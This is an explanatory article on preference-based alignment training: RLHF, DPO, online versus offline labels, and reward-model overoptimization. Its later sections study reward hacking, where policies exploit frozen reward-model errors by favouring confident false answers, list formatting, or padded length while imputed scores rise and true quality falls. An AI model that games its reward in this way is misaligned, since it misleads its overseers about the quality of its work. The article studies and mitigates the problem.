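# Generating fresh model outputs without fresh human judgments in alignment training

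## Samples and labels as separate ingredients

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model's behavior toward what people want, after the model has learned to continue text and follow instructions. In much of this training, people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers use thousands of these preferences to change how the model answers. The best-known such procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI named as the training method when it announced ChatGPT in 2022.

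Developers pay people to read answers, while a model can write new ones cheaply. A developer who has bought one batch of human choices can therefore keep training on the answers those people read, or have the model write new answers and find a cheaper way to judge them. It is not obvious why new answers should help without new human judgments, and the question is hard to state without some vocabulary.

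The *prompt* $x$ is the question or instruction, and the *response* $y$ is the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response and generates text by sampling from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so the model being trained is the policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an unchanged copy of the model from the start of training, and most methods keep $\pi_\theta$ fairly close to it.

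### From choices to a training signal

A *preference label* is a record of which of two responses to a prompt a judge found better. To train on such records, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every response has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

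$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change them.

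A *reward model* estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces a single number, and fit it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the labeled pairs, where $y_c$ is the response the judge chose and $y_r$ the one the judge rejected. The fitted model can then score any response, including ones no person has read. These scores are *imputed labels*, meaning scores or preferences that a model assigns in place of a person. If developers don't update the model while the policy trains, it is a *frozen reward model*.

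Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The left-hand part is the average score. The KL term is the *reverse KL*, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, averaged over the policy's own responses; the forward version would average over the reference policy's responses. A response that the policy produces ten times as often as the reference policy contributes $\log 10$, about 2.3, to that average, so the penalty is large when the policy often writes things the reference policy hardly ever wrote. The constant $\beta$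 sets the penalty's strength. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the recipe to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave the penalty several purposes, including keeping the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid.

Both averages are taken over responses from the current policy, which is why RLHF involves generation. The usual optimizer, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

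Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, reaches the same objective without generating anything. The objective has a known best solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is a normalizing sum over all possible responses and far too large to compute. Let $h_\pi(x,y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ stand for how far a policy $\pi$ has raised the log-probability of a response above its value under the reference policy. Solving for the score then gives $r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the labels yields the DPO loss:

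$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c) - \beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labeled pairs. The logarithm $h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c)$ measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference policy, and $h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)$ does the same for the rejected response. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the gap between them into a predicted chance that the judge would choose $y_c$, and the loss falls as this chance rises. With a large $\beta$, a small shift in probabilities can fit a label, so the policy stays near the reference policy. At the start of training, both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance is one half, and the loss is $\log 2$. Each step raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the largest steps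 on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the gap grows by $\log 4$. Halving the chosen response's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth also widens the gap by $\log 4$, so the loss is the same. But both responses have now become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to other responses that have no label. Lambert calls this preference displacement. He suggests it as a possible reason why methods that generate responses during training do better, but notes that its practical effect is not well known.

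### Where responses come from and who judges them

The DPO loss does not specify where the response pairs or their labels come from. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by varying the parts of one algorithm. In the starting version, the policy writes two responses to each prompt, a fixed reward model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step. Replacing the reward model with a trusted annotator changes the labels but not the sampling. If the responses also come from the starting model throughout, instead of from the changing policy, the result is ordinary DPO. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats data and feedback as components that a developer can choose independently of the algorithm.

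Training responses can come from a fixed dataset, assembled beforehand from human writing, other models' output or the starting model's own output. They can also be *fresh samples* (many papers say "on-policy"), which the current policy or a recent version of it generates during training. DPO on fresh samples with imputed or new labels is called *online DPO*.

In ordinary DPO, the labels are old human choices between stored responses. A frozen reward model can instead supply scores for either fresh or stored responses. PPO uses it to score fresh samples, while reward-weighted regression trains on stored responses and gives more weight to those with high scores. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) sorts methods by whether they explicitly draw new responses or learn only from existing data.

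An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to pick the better response, often under written criteria. In distilled DPO, the method behind the chat model Zephyr, several models write responses and a stronger one such as GPT-4 ranks them. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes the procedure and classes it as both off-policy and offline, since outside models write and judge the responses. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, brought the AI judge into the training loop. The current policy writes two responses, the judge picks one, and the policy immediately trains on the result. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the prohibitive cost of human feedback as the reason for using a model as the judge in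 this loop.

The policy can also judge itself. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) describes self-rewarding language models, in which the model being trained grades its own responses, trains on those grades with DPO, and repeats the process. Majority voting is a simpler version for questions with a definite answer. The model's most frequent answer to a question serves as the label for all its answers to that question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether this practice is sound.

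Some training uses responses without preference labels. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates selected responses, and HyPO, a hybrid of DPO and sampling, uses fresh responses only to estimate the reverse KL. *Fresh human labels* are at the other extreme. People make these judgments during training, on the policy's own recent responses. Ziegler and colleagues collected them for their summarization models and retrained the reward model as new labels arrived.

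| Source of the label | Stored responses | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| People, before training | DPO | impossible |
| Frozen reward model | Reward-weighted regression | RLHF with PPO |
| AI judge | Distilled DPO | Online AI feedback |
| The policy itself | possible, but unusual | Self-rewarding language models |
| No preference label | Instruction fine-tuning | HyPO's KL estimate |
| People, during training, on the policy's recent responses | excluded by definition | Online data collection of Ziegler and colleagues |

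The cell marked impossible is empty because the policy writes fresh samples during training, so nobody can have judged them beforehand. Any method that uses fresh samples needs labels for them, and it can reuse old human labels only through a model that generalizes from them. Annotators could label stored pairs during training, but those labels would not count as fresh human labels because they would not be about the policy's recent output.

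### Two meanings of "online"

Researchers usually mark these differences with the words "online" and "offline", and they do not agree on which ingredient the words describe.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "online" and "offline" to describe the responses. It compares two training arms that share a loss function closely related to DPO. The offline arm takes its response pairs from a fixed dataset, while in the online arm the current policy generates the pairs and a preference model ranks them. The preference model is trained on the same dataset the offline arm uses and then stays fixed, so the online arm uses no judgments that were unavailable to the offline arm.

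Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use "offline" and "online" to describe the labels. In their offline RLHF, the starting model writes all the responses that annotators compare (in their experiments, a large reward model stands in for the annotators). They fit a reward model to those choices and then keep it fixed while they train the policy. At every training step, the current policy writes a new pair of responses for the fixed reward model to compare. Tang and colleagues call essentially the same arrangement online. Asghari and colleagues call a method online only if annotators keep choosing between the changing policy's responses and those choices keep updating the reward model.

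The same kind of training therefore does better than a policy trained on stored pairs in one paper, and worse than a method that receives new labels in the other. The terms have already caused some confusion. Asghari and colleagues cite the 2024 result as evidence for online methods and attribute the advantage to on-policy sampling. But their offline baseline also trains on the policy's current responses, so on-policy sampling during policy training cannot by itself explain the gap they report.

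The older of the two usages in this literature applies "online" and "offline" to the labels rather than the samples. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used "online" for continued human labeling and "offline" for labels on the original model's samples only, although PPO generated two million fresh responses in both cases. A good argument for this usage is that "offline" in reinforcement learning generally means that no new data arrive from the real environment, and in preference training the environment is human judgment. A reward model is a simulation that developers build from old data, so training against it adds no observations. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* accordingly classes on-policy training with a reward model as "offline model-based RL".

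Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the terms online and offline "lack a unified definition." They adopt the convention of counting the reward model's output as a signal from the environment, which makes RLHF online and DPO offline. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reserves "online" for newly generated data and classes querying annotators separately, as active learning. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) calls feedback online when a person or an AI labels responses sampled during training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference optimization between offline preference training and on-policy reinforcement learning, because the responses come from the learner but the supervision still takes the form of preferences.

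Singhal and colleagues describe methods of this kind most precisely, as "online with respect to the policy" but "not online with respect to preferences". By this description, standard RLHF with PPO is only partly online, because it uses fresh samples but old human judgments. Contrasting "online RLHF" with "offline DPO" hides this, so it is safer to state separately who wrote the responses and who judged them.

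### Borderline cases

Samples are rarely perfectly fresh. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch of responses, with one update per pass, so by the last update the responses were three updates old. Larger systems often generate on one set of machines and update on another, and the copy of the model that generates responses lags behind the copy being updated. Lambert notes that keeping the two copies exactly synchronized slows training substantially, and that designers of such systems presume that nearly on-policy data is good enough. Many also reweight each token by the ratio of its probabilities under the two copies, with a cap on the weight. Tang and colleagues tested how much staleness training tolerates by shuffling the order of a stream of online data, and found that a little shuffling did no harm but a lot did. A response from a few updates ago therefore counts as fresh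 and one from the start of a long run does not, but no particular number of updates separates the two.

Refitting a reward model during training adds no human judgments if the labels stay the same. When a developer refits it halfway through from a new initialization, its scores on fresh samples will shift somewhat, but for the purpose of tracing benefits it still belongs in the same row as the frozen model. Ziegler and colleagues refitted their reward model from scratch 19 times in the online case, which counted as online because each refit included labels the previous one had lacked. Asghari and colleagues define an in-between scheme, periodic RLHF, which collects new choices every 400 batches of 64 prompts and then fits everything again. It is also a source of new labels, though they arrive 25,600 at a time and always lag somewhat behind the policy.

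*AERO* (2026) combines two label sources in one run. An outside judge labels the fresh pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and the ensemble labels the rest. The policy trains on all the pairs, but the ensemble trains only on those the outside judge labeled, because training on its own guesses would gradually corrupt its estimates. A run like this belongs in two rows of the table, so its results can't be attributed to either row alone.

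Human labels given once, before training, to the starting model's own responses are the hardest to classify. They match the policy as closely as possible when they are given, but the policy changes with the first update, and Gao and colleagues count data from the starting model as off-policy for every later version. The table therefore groups these labels with the old human ones, though they differ from labels on other models' text. Tang and colleagues found that stored data helped more when they resembled the starting policy's output, and they remark that training on such data mimics the first stage of an online run. Developers disagree on how much this closeness matters. Lambert reports that work around the open model Tülu 3 favored including some responses from the model under training. The later Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took every chosen response from one outside model and every rejected response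 from a much weaker one, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses.

### Two comparisons

Separating samples from labels allows two comparisons that show what resampling contributes. One holds the source of the labels fixed and changes the responses. In its strictest form, the same frozen reward model or AI judge ranks stored pairs in one run and fresh pairs in another, with the same loss and the same amount of training, so any difference must come from the samples. The main experiment of Tang and colleagues is close to this. Both arms rely on the same underlying judgments, but the offline policy learns from those labels directly, while the online policy learns from a model's generalization of them.

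The other comparison holds the sampling method fixed and changes the source of the labels, which can be a frozen reward model, an AI judge, the policy itself or a person. Only fresh samples allow all four, since fresh human labels have no counterpart on stored responses. A developer can hold the sampling rule constant but not the text it produces, because different labels push the policy in different directions and the runs generate different responses after some updates.

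A comparison that changes both the samples and the labels cannot show which change mattered. For example, moving from DPO on old human pairs to online AI feedback replaces stored responses with fresh ones and human annotators with a language model. If the policy improves, the cause may be the fresh responses, the new judge or the combination. Separating them takes at least one further run, in which the AI judge labels the stored pairs.

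## Scoring fresh samples with a frozen reward model

Standard RLHF combines fresh samples with old human labels in six steps:

1. Fit the reward model to the stored pairs by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Freeze its parameters.
3. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current policy write one or more responses to each.
4. Score every response with the reward model.
5. Update the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.
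6. Return to step 3 with the updated policy.

People contribute only to the first step. The prompts in step 3 need no labels, so they can include ones that no annotator ever saw.

The loop aims at the same best policy $\pi^*$ that underlies DPO, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Moving the score inside the logarithm of the KL term shows why no policy does better on a given prompt:

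$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL on the right is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise.

Suppose the reference policy gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the frozen scores are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying the probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$ gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to 2.15. Dividing each by that sum gives the new policy's probabilities, about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The average score rises from 0.50 to 1.06.

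With three responses, we can calculate $\pi^*$ directly, but a language model has far too many possible responses to list. Training therefore has to approach $\pi^*$ through samples, and there are several ways to do that.

### Turning scores into updates

Policy-gradient methods use the scores as weights. REINFORCE, the simplest, gives each sampled response a penalized score $R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ and moves the parameters along the average of

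$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where the baseline $b$ is a typical penalized score for the prompt. Responses that beat the baseline become more likely. At the first update in the example, the penalty is zero and the average score is 0.5, so the three responses get weights of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. At the best policy, $R$ equals $\log Z$, about 0.77, for all three responses. With that baseline every weight is zero, and the policy stops changing.

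PPO makes several updates from each batch. It multiplies each weight by the ratio of the current probability to the probability at the time of sampling (token by token, in practice), and it removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. It usually trains a second network to predict the baseline. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes PPO as unstable and sensitive to its settings, and adds that it often needs a reward model, a baseline network and a reference model in memory alongside the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against thinking of the procedure as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss, because the policy's updates keep changing the distribution it learns from.

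A developer can avoid policy gradients by training the policy to imitate good samples. In reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), the policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest, as if it were a human demonstration. Reinforced self-training (ReST) generates a large batch and fine-tunes on it repeatedly, each time raising the minimum score for keeping a response. Xiong and colleagues call RAFT a stable baseline with little to tune, and note that the Llama 2 project used it.

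Picking the top response out of $n$ is called *best-of-n* sampling, which developers also use without training. With four draws from the reference policy in the example, the third response is selected if it appears at least once, which has probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. If the policy learns to imitate the selected responses perfectly and the developer repeats the round, the probability rises to 81%, the same as for best-of-16 from the original policy. Basic RAFT has no KL penalty, so the number of rounds controls how far the policy moves from the reference policy, as $\beta$ does in methods with the penalty.

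Statistical rejection sampling (RSO), which Liu, Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023, draws from $\pi^*$ before any policy has learned it. The starting model writes a response, and the developer keeps it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score. In the example, the three responses are kept with probabilities 0.14, 0.37 and 1, so the kept responses follow the distribution 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 exactly. The reward model then ranks pairs of kept responses, and the policy trains on them with a loss like DPO's. The example keeps only 29% of the draws, and with real responses a small $\beta$ can make that share very low. RSO imitates fresh sampling by filtering responses that come from the starting model throughout training.

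Online DPO needs only one pair of responses per prompt. When the policy generates more than two, the usual rule labels the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The label depends only on the order of the scores, so a one-point lead, which gives a 73% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula, is treated as a certain win. Since the same pair always gets the same label, widening the gap between the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses always lowers the loss, and $\beta$ no longer determines a point where training should settle.

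Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how much this rule gains from extra samples. They used a single round, with the starting model writing all the responses before training. As the number of responses per prompt grew from 5 to 200, the trained Llama and Mistral models mostly failed to improve on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, and some got worse. They then trained 84 policies on pairs from different points of the score distribution. The best results usually came from rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean instead of the worst one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two below gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than the usual rule. Pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the mean gave 34.6%.

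Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the pairs with the most extreme scores gave the lowest training loss. Their practical recipe takes the chosen response from all $n$ samples and the rejected one from a random five. Performance with this recipe improved as $n$ grew, up to a point. They use the worst of five to approximate two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 below. The recipe may work simply because it avoids the extreme low end.

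None of the training methods reaches the highest average reward-model score possible at a given KL. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) computed that limit for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to it throughout. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average score of several responses to the same prompt) stayed well below it, even after an extensive search over settings. But best-of-n needed up to almost 10,000 responses per prompt, which is impractical in a deployed system. The limit also concerns only the imputed score, so reaching it is useful only if that score is accurate.

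### When the frozen score is wrong

Suppose the third response in the example is a confident, well-formatted answer that is false, and its true value is −1. The reference policy rarely writes such answers, so annotators saw few of them, and the reward model gave this one a score of 2 for its style. The other two scores are correct. The average true value falls from $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.20$ under the reference policy to $0.38 - 0.34 = 0.04$ under the new policy, although the average imputed score more than doubles.

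This is *overoptimization*, the stage at which the imputed score keeps rising while true quality falls. A smaller $\beta$ makes it worse:

| $\beta$ | Reverse KL | Probability of third response | Average imputed score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.66 | 1.59 | −0.39 |
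| 0.25 | 2.02 | 0.95 | 1.94 | −0.89 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula for how much training changes the average true value of responses. The change equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between a response's true value and $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. In the example, the factors are 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43 at $\beta = 1$. The worst response has the largest factor, and the covariance is −0.16, which equals the change in average true value from 0.20 to 0.04.

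Drawing more samples does not expose the error. With a million responses from the new policy, the developer would know the average imputed score to about three decimal places, and would know that the third response makes up 34% of the output. But the frozen model would score that response 2 every time, and the procedure never uses its true value of −1, so the data would look the same if the response really were worth 2. To find the error, the developer needs a judgment of that response from a source other than the frozen model.

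Choosing among more samples can make the chosen response worse. With best-of-n on the same three responses, the average true value is 0.20 for one draw, 0.26 for two, 0.18 for four and −0.63 for sixteen. Two draws mostly shift the choice from the first response to the second, but sixteen usually include the third. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true value either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem also allows an immediate decline, which the table shows for this example.

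### Measuring the curve with a gold model

Tracking true quality during training would take many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold reward model*, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and recorded the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

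The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, and the starting score set to zero, two curves fitted the data well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast the gold score improves and $b$ how fast that improvement shrinks. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, with a gain of $a^2/4b$, so halving $b$ doubles the maximum gain. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The RL formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it is probably inaccurate very close to the starting policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

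Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same change in gold score, both while the score rose and while it fell. KL is therefore a poor scale for comparing the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against imputed score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. The coefficient $b$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, while $a$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

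More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the effect did not follow a comparably simple rule. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The limit was the number of labels, since training on the same labels four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while four times as many labels improved it substantially.

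Random error alone would not produce the fall in true quality. Suppose the imputed score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high imputed score then selects partly for noise, so true quality still rises, but by only a fraction of the imputed gain (half, if the true score and the noise have equal variance). For true quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy's outputs become less like the labeled ones. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labeled data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think errors of this kind explain most of the decline.

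The gold-model design has a limitation that later work inherits. The experiment measures how a small model differs from a larger one, but not how real annotators' labels can differ from what people want.

### How far the pattern holds for current reward models

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across model sizes and alignment methods, including DPO. DPO has no separate reward model, but its performance can still decline, sometimes before one full pass over the data. Two experiments from autumn 2026 add detail about newer models, one on the number of labels and the other on the kind of judge.

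In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the true gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true value. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2M$. The expected maximum of that many normal values is at most about $\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean. Separately, a KL of $K$ limits the gain to at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the labels contain no more information for further optimization to use.

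Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. $\sqrt{\log M}$ itself grows by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest reward model, a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, and some of the benefit of more data may come from the variety of prompts. They optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting stored samples, and left policy training to future work.

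In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies using generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdicts as text and may reason first. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories labeled by votes, and it agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. They used its verdicts to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, froze them, and used each one to label fresh pairs during about 460 steps of online DPO.

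Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on stored stories more often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the direct judges produced the policies with the highest gold ratings. In a separate run, a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on old responses was therefore a poor guide to how well a judge would work on new responses produced during training.

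Gold ratings also fell after a peak, by an average of 130 Elo points with reasoning judges and 60 with the others (Elo is a rating computed from wins and losses in paired comparisons). In the worst reported case, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge dropped from 803 to 501, while one trained with an untrained judge of the same size had reached 542 by then. Larger judges helped even when they were already bigger than the policy, which agrees with the 2022 result.

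The evidence is weaker for the ranking of the two kinds of judge than for the decline. The gold judge also answers directly and belongs to the same model family, so it may share the biases of the direct-answer judges, which ranked higher. A different model compared 80 pairs of outputs and preferred the direct-answer side in 42, which is too close to an even split to settle the ranking. Outputs with high gold ratings could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the direct-answer judge opened with the same line.

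### Remedies that need no new labels

A KL penalty limits how far a wrong score can move the policy, but it does not correct the score. In the example, the third response is overrated by 3 points. Compared with training on the true scores, this error multiplies the response's odds against either of the others by $e^3$, about 20, when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 400 when $\beta$ is 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this exponential dependence on the error and on $1/\beta$ in general. A large $\beta$ limits both the damage from wrong scores and the benefit of correct ones.

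Results differ on how much penalty to use. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL. It made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization with a single reward model, and this reduced performance considerably. Raychev and colleagues got their best result from the smallest value they tried. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Coefficients can't be compared between reward models with different scales, and the right one depends on the size of the errors, which the developer can't observe.

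The penalty also weakens if the developer replaces the reference with the latest policy after each round, as some iterative methods do. After $k$ full rounds, the result is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$ up to rescaling, which is what one round would give with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Two rounds at $\beta = 1$ would lower the true value in the example to −0.39. Xiong and colleagues keep the starting model as the reference throughout.

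Early stopping works if the developer knows when to stop. With reasoning judges of 4 billion parameters, Raychev and colleagues saw the gold rating peak near step 130 for their largest policy, near step 320 for the second largest, and close to the end of the run for the two smallest. No fixed number of steps would have suited all four. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds the best $n$ for best-of-n, but it takes true scores as input. New human judgments on recent samples would show the turning point directly, but collecting them is the expense this procedure is meant to avoid.

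A partial substitute for new human labels is to split the old ones, fit a reward model to each part, train the policy against one model and score its outputs with the other. An earlier study of helpful and harmless assistants did this and found that the two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that this check may understate overoptimization, because both reward models were pretrained on the same data and can share mistakes. In their experiments, a large language model prompted to act as a judge detected more overoptimization than an evaluator fitted to the same preference data as the reward models.

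A developer can use disagreement among reward models as a warning by fitting an ensemble of them to the same labels with different random seeds and combining their scores. Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic, meaning they lower the score of any response the models disagree about. Suppose four of five models score the third response at 2, one scores it at −1, and all five agree on the other two. At $\beta = 1$, the resulting policy has a true value of 0.23 with the mean, 0.38 with the variance penalty (at a weight of 0.5), and 0.54 with the minimum. The minimum lowers a response's score even if only one model scores it low. If all five models score the third response at 2, the policy's true value is 0.04 again under every rule.

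Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold standard and, in some runs, flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n, both pessimistic rules prevented any visible decline in the gold score up to 12,500 samples, while using the mean still led to a decline when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the pessimistic rules only reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of that required with a single reward model, eliminated the remaining overoptimization without noticeably reducing performance.

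Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human labels. They pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but their scores diverged on optimized responses. The divergence was greatest between models from different pretraining runs, so ensembles that combined those runs worked best. In best-of-n summarization, the summaries picked by the largest such ensemble beat the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single model.

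But every model in the ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness against the ensemble, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy grew shorter and dropped their numbers. They suggest that the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the labeled data, so their agreement there doesn't show that they are accurate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that the models' average score would produce, including any bias they share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem when language models evaluated answers to school mathematics problems. A group of evaluators gave smoother scores than a single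 one, but accuracy still fell late in training while the group's score kept rising.

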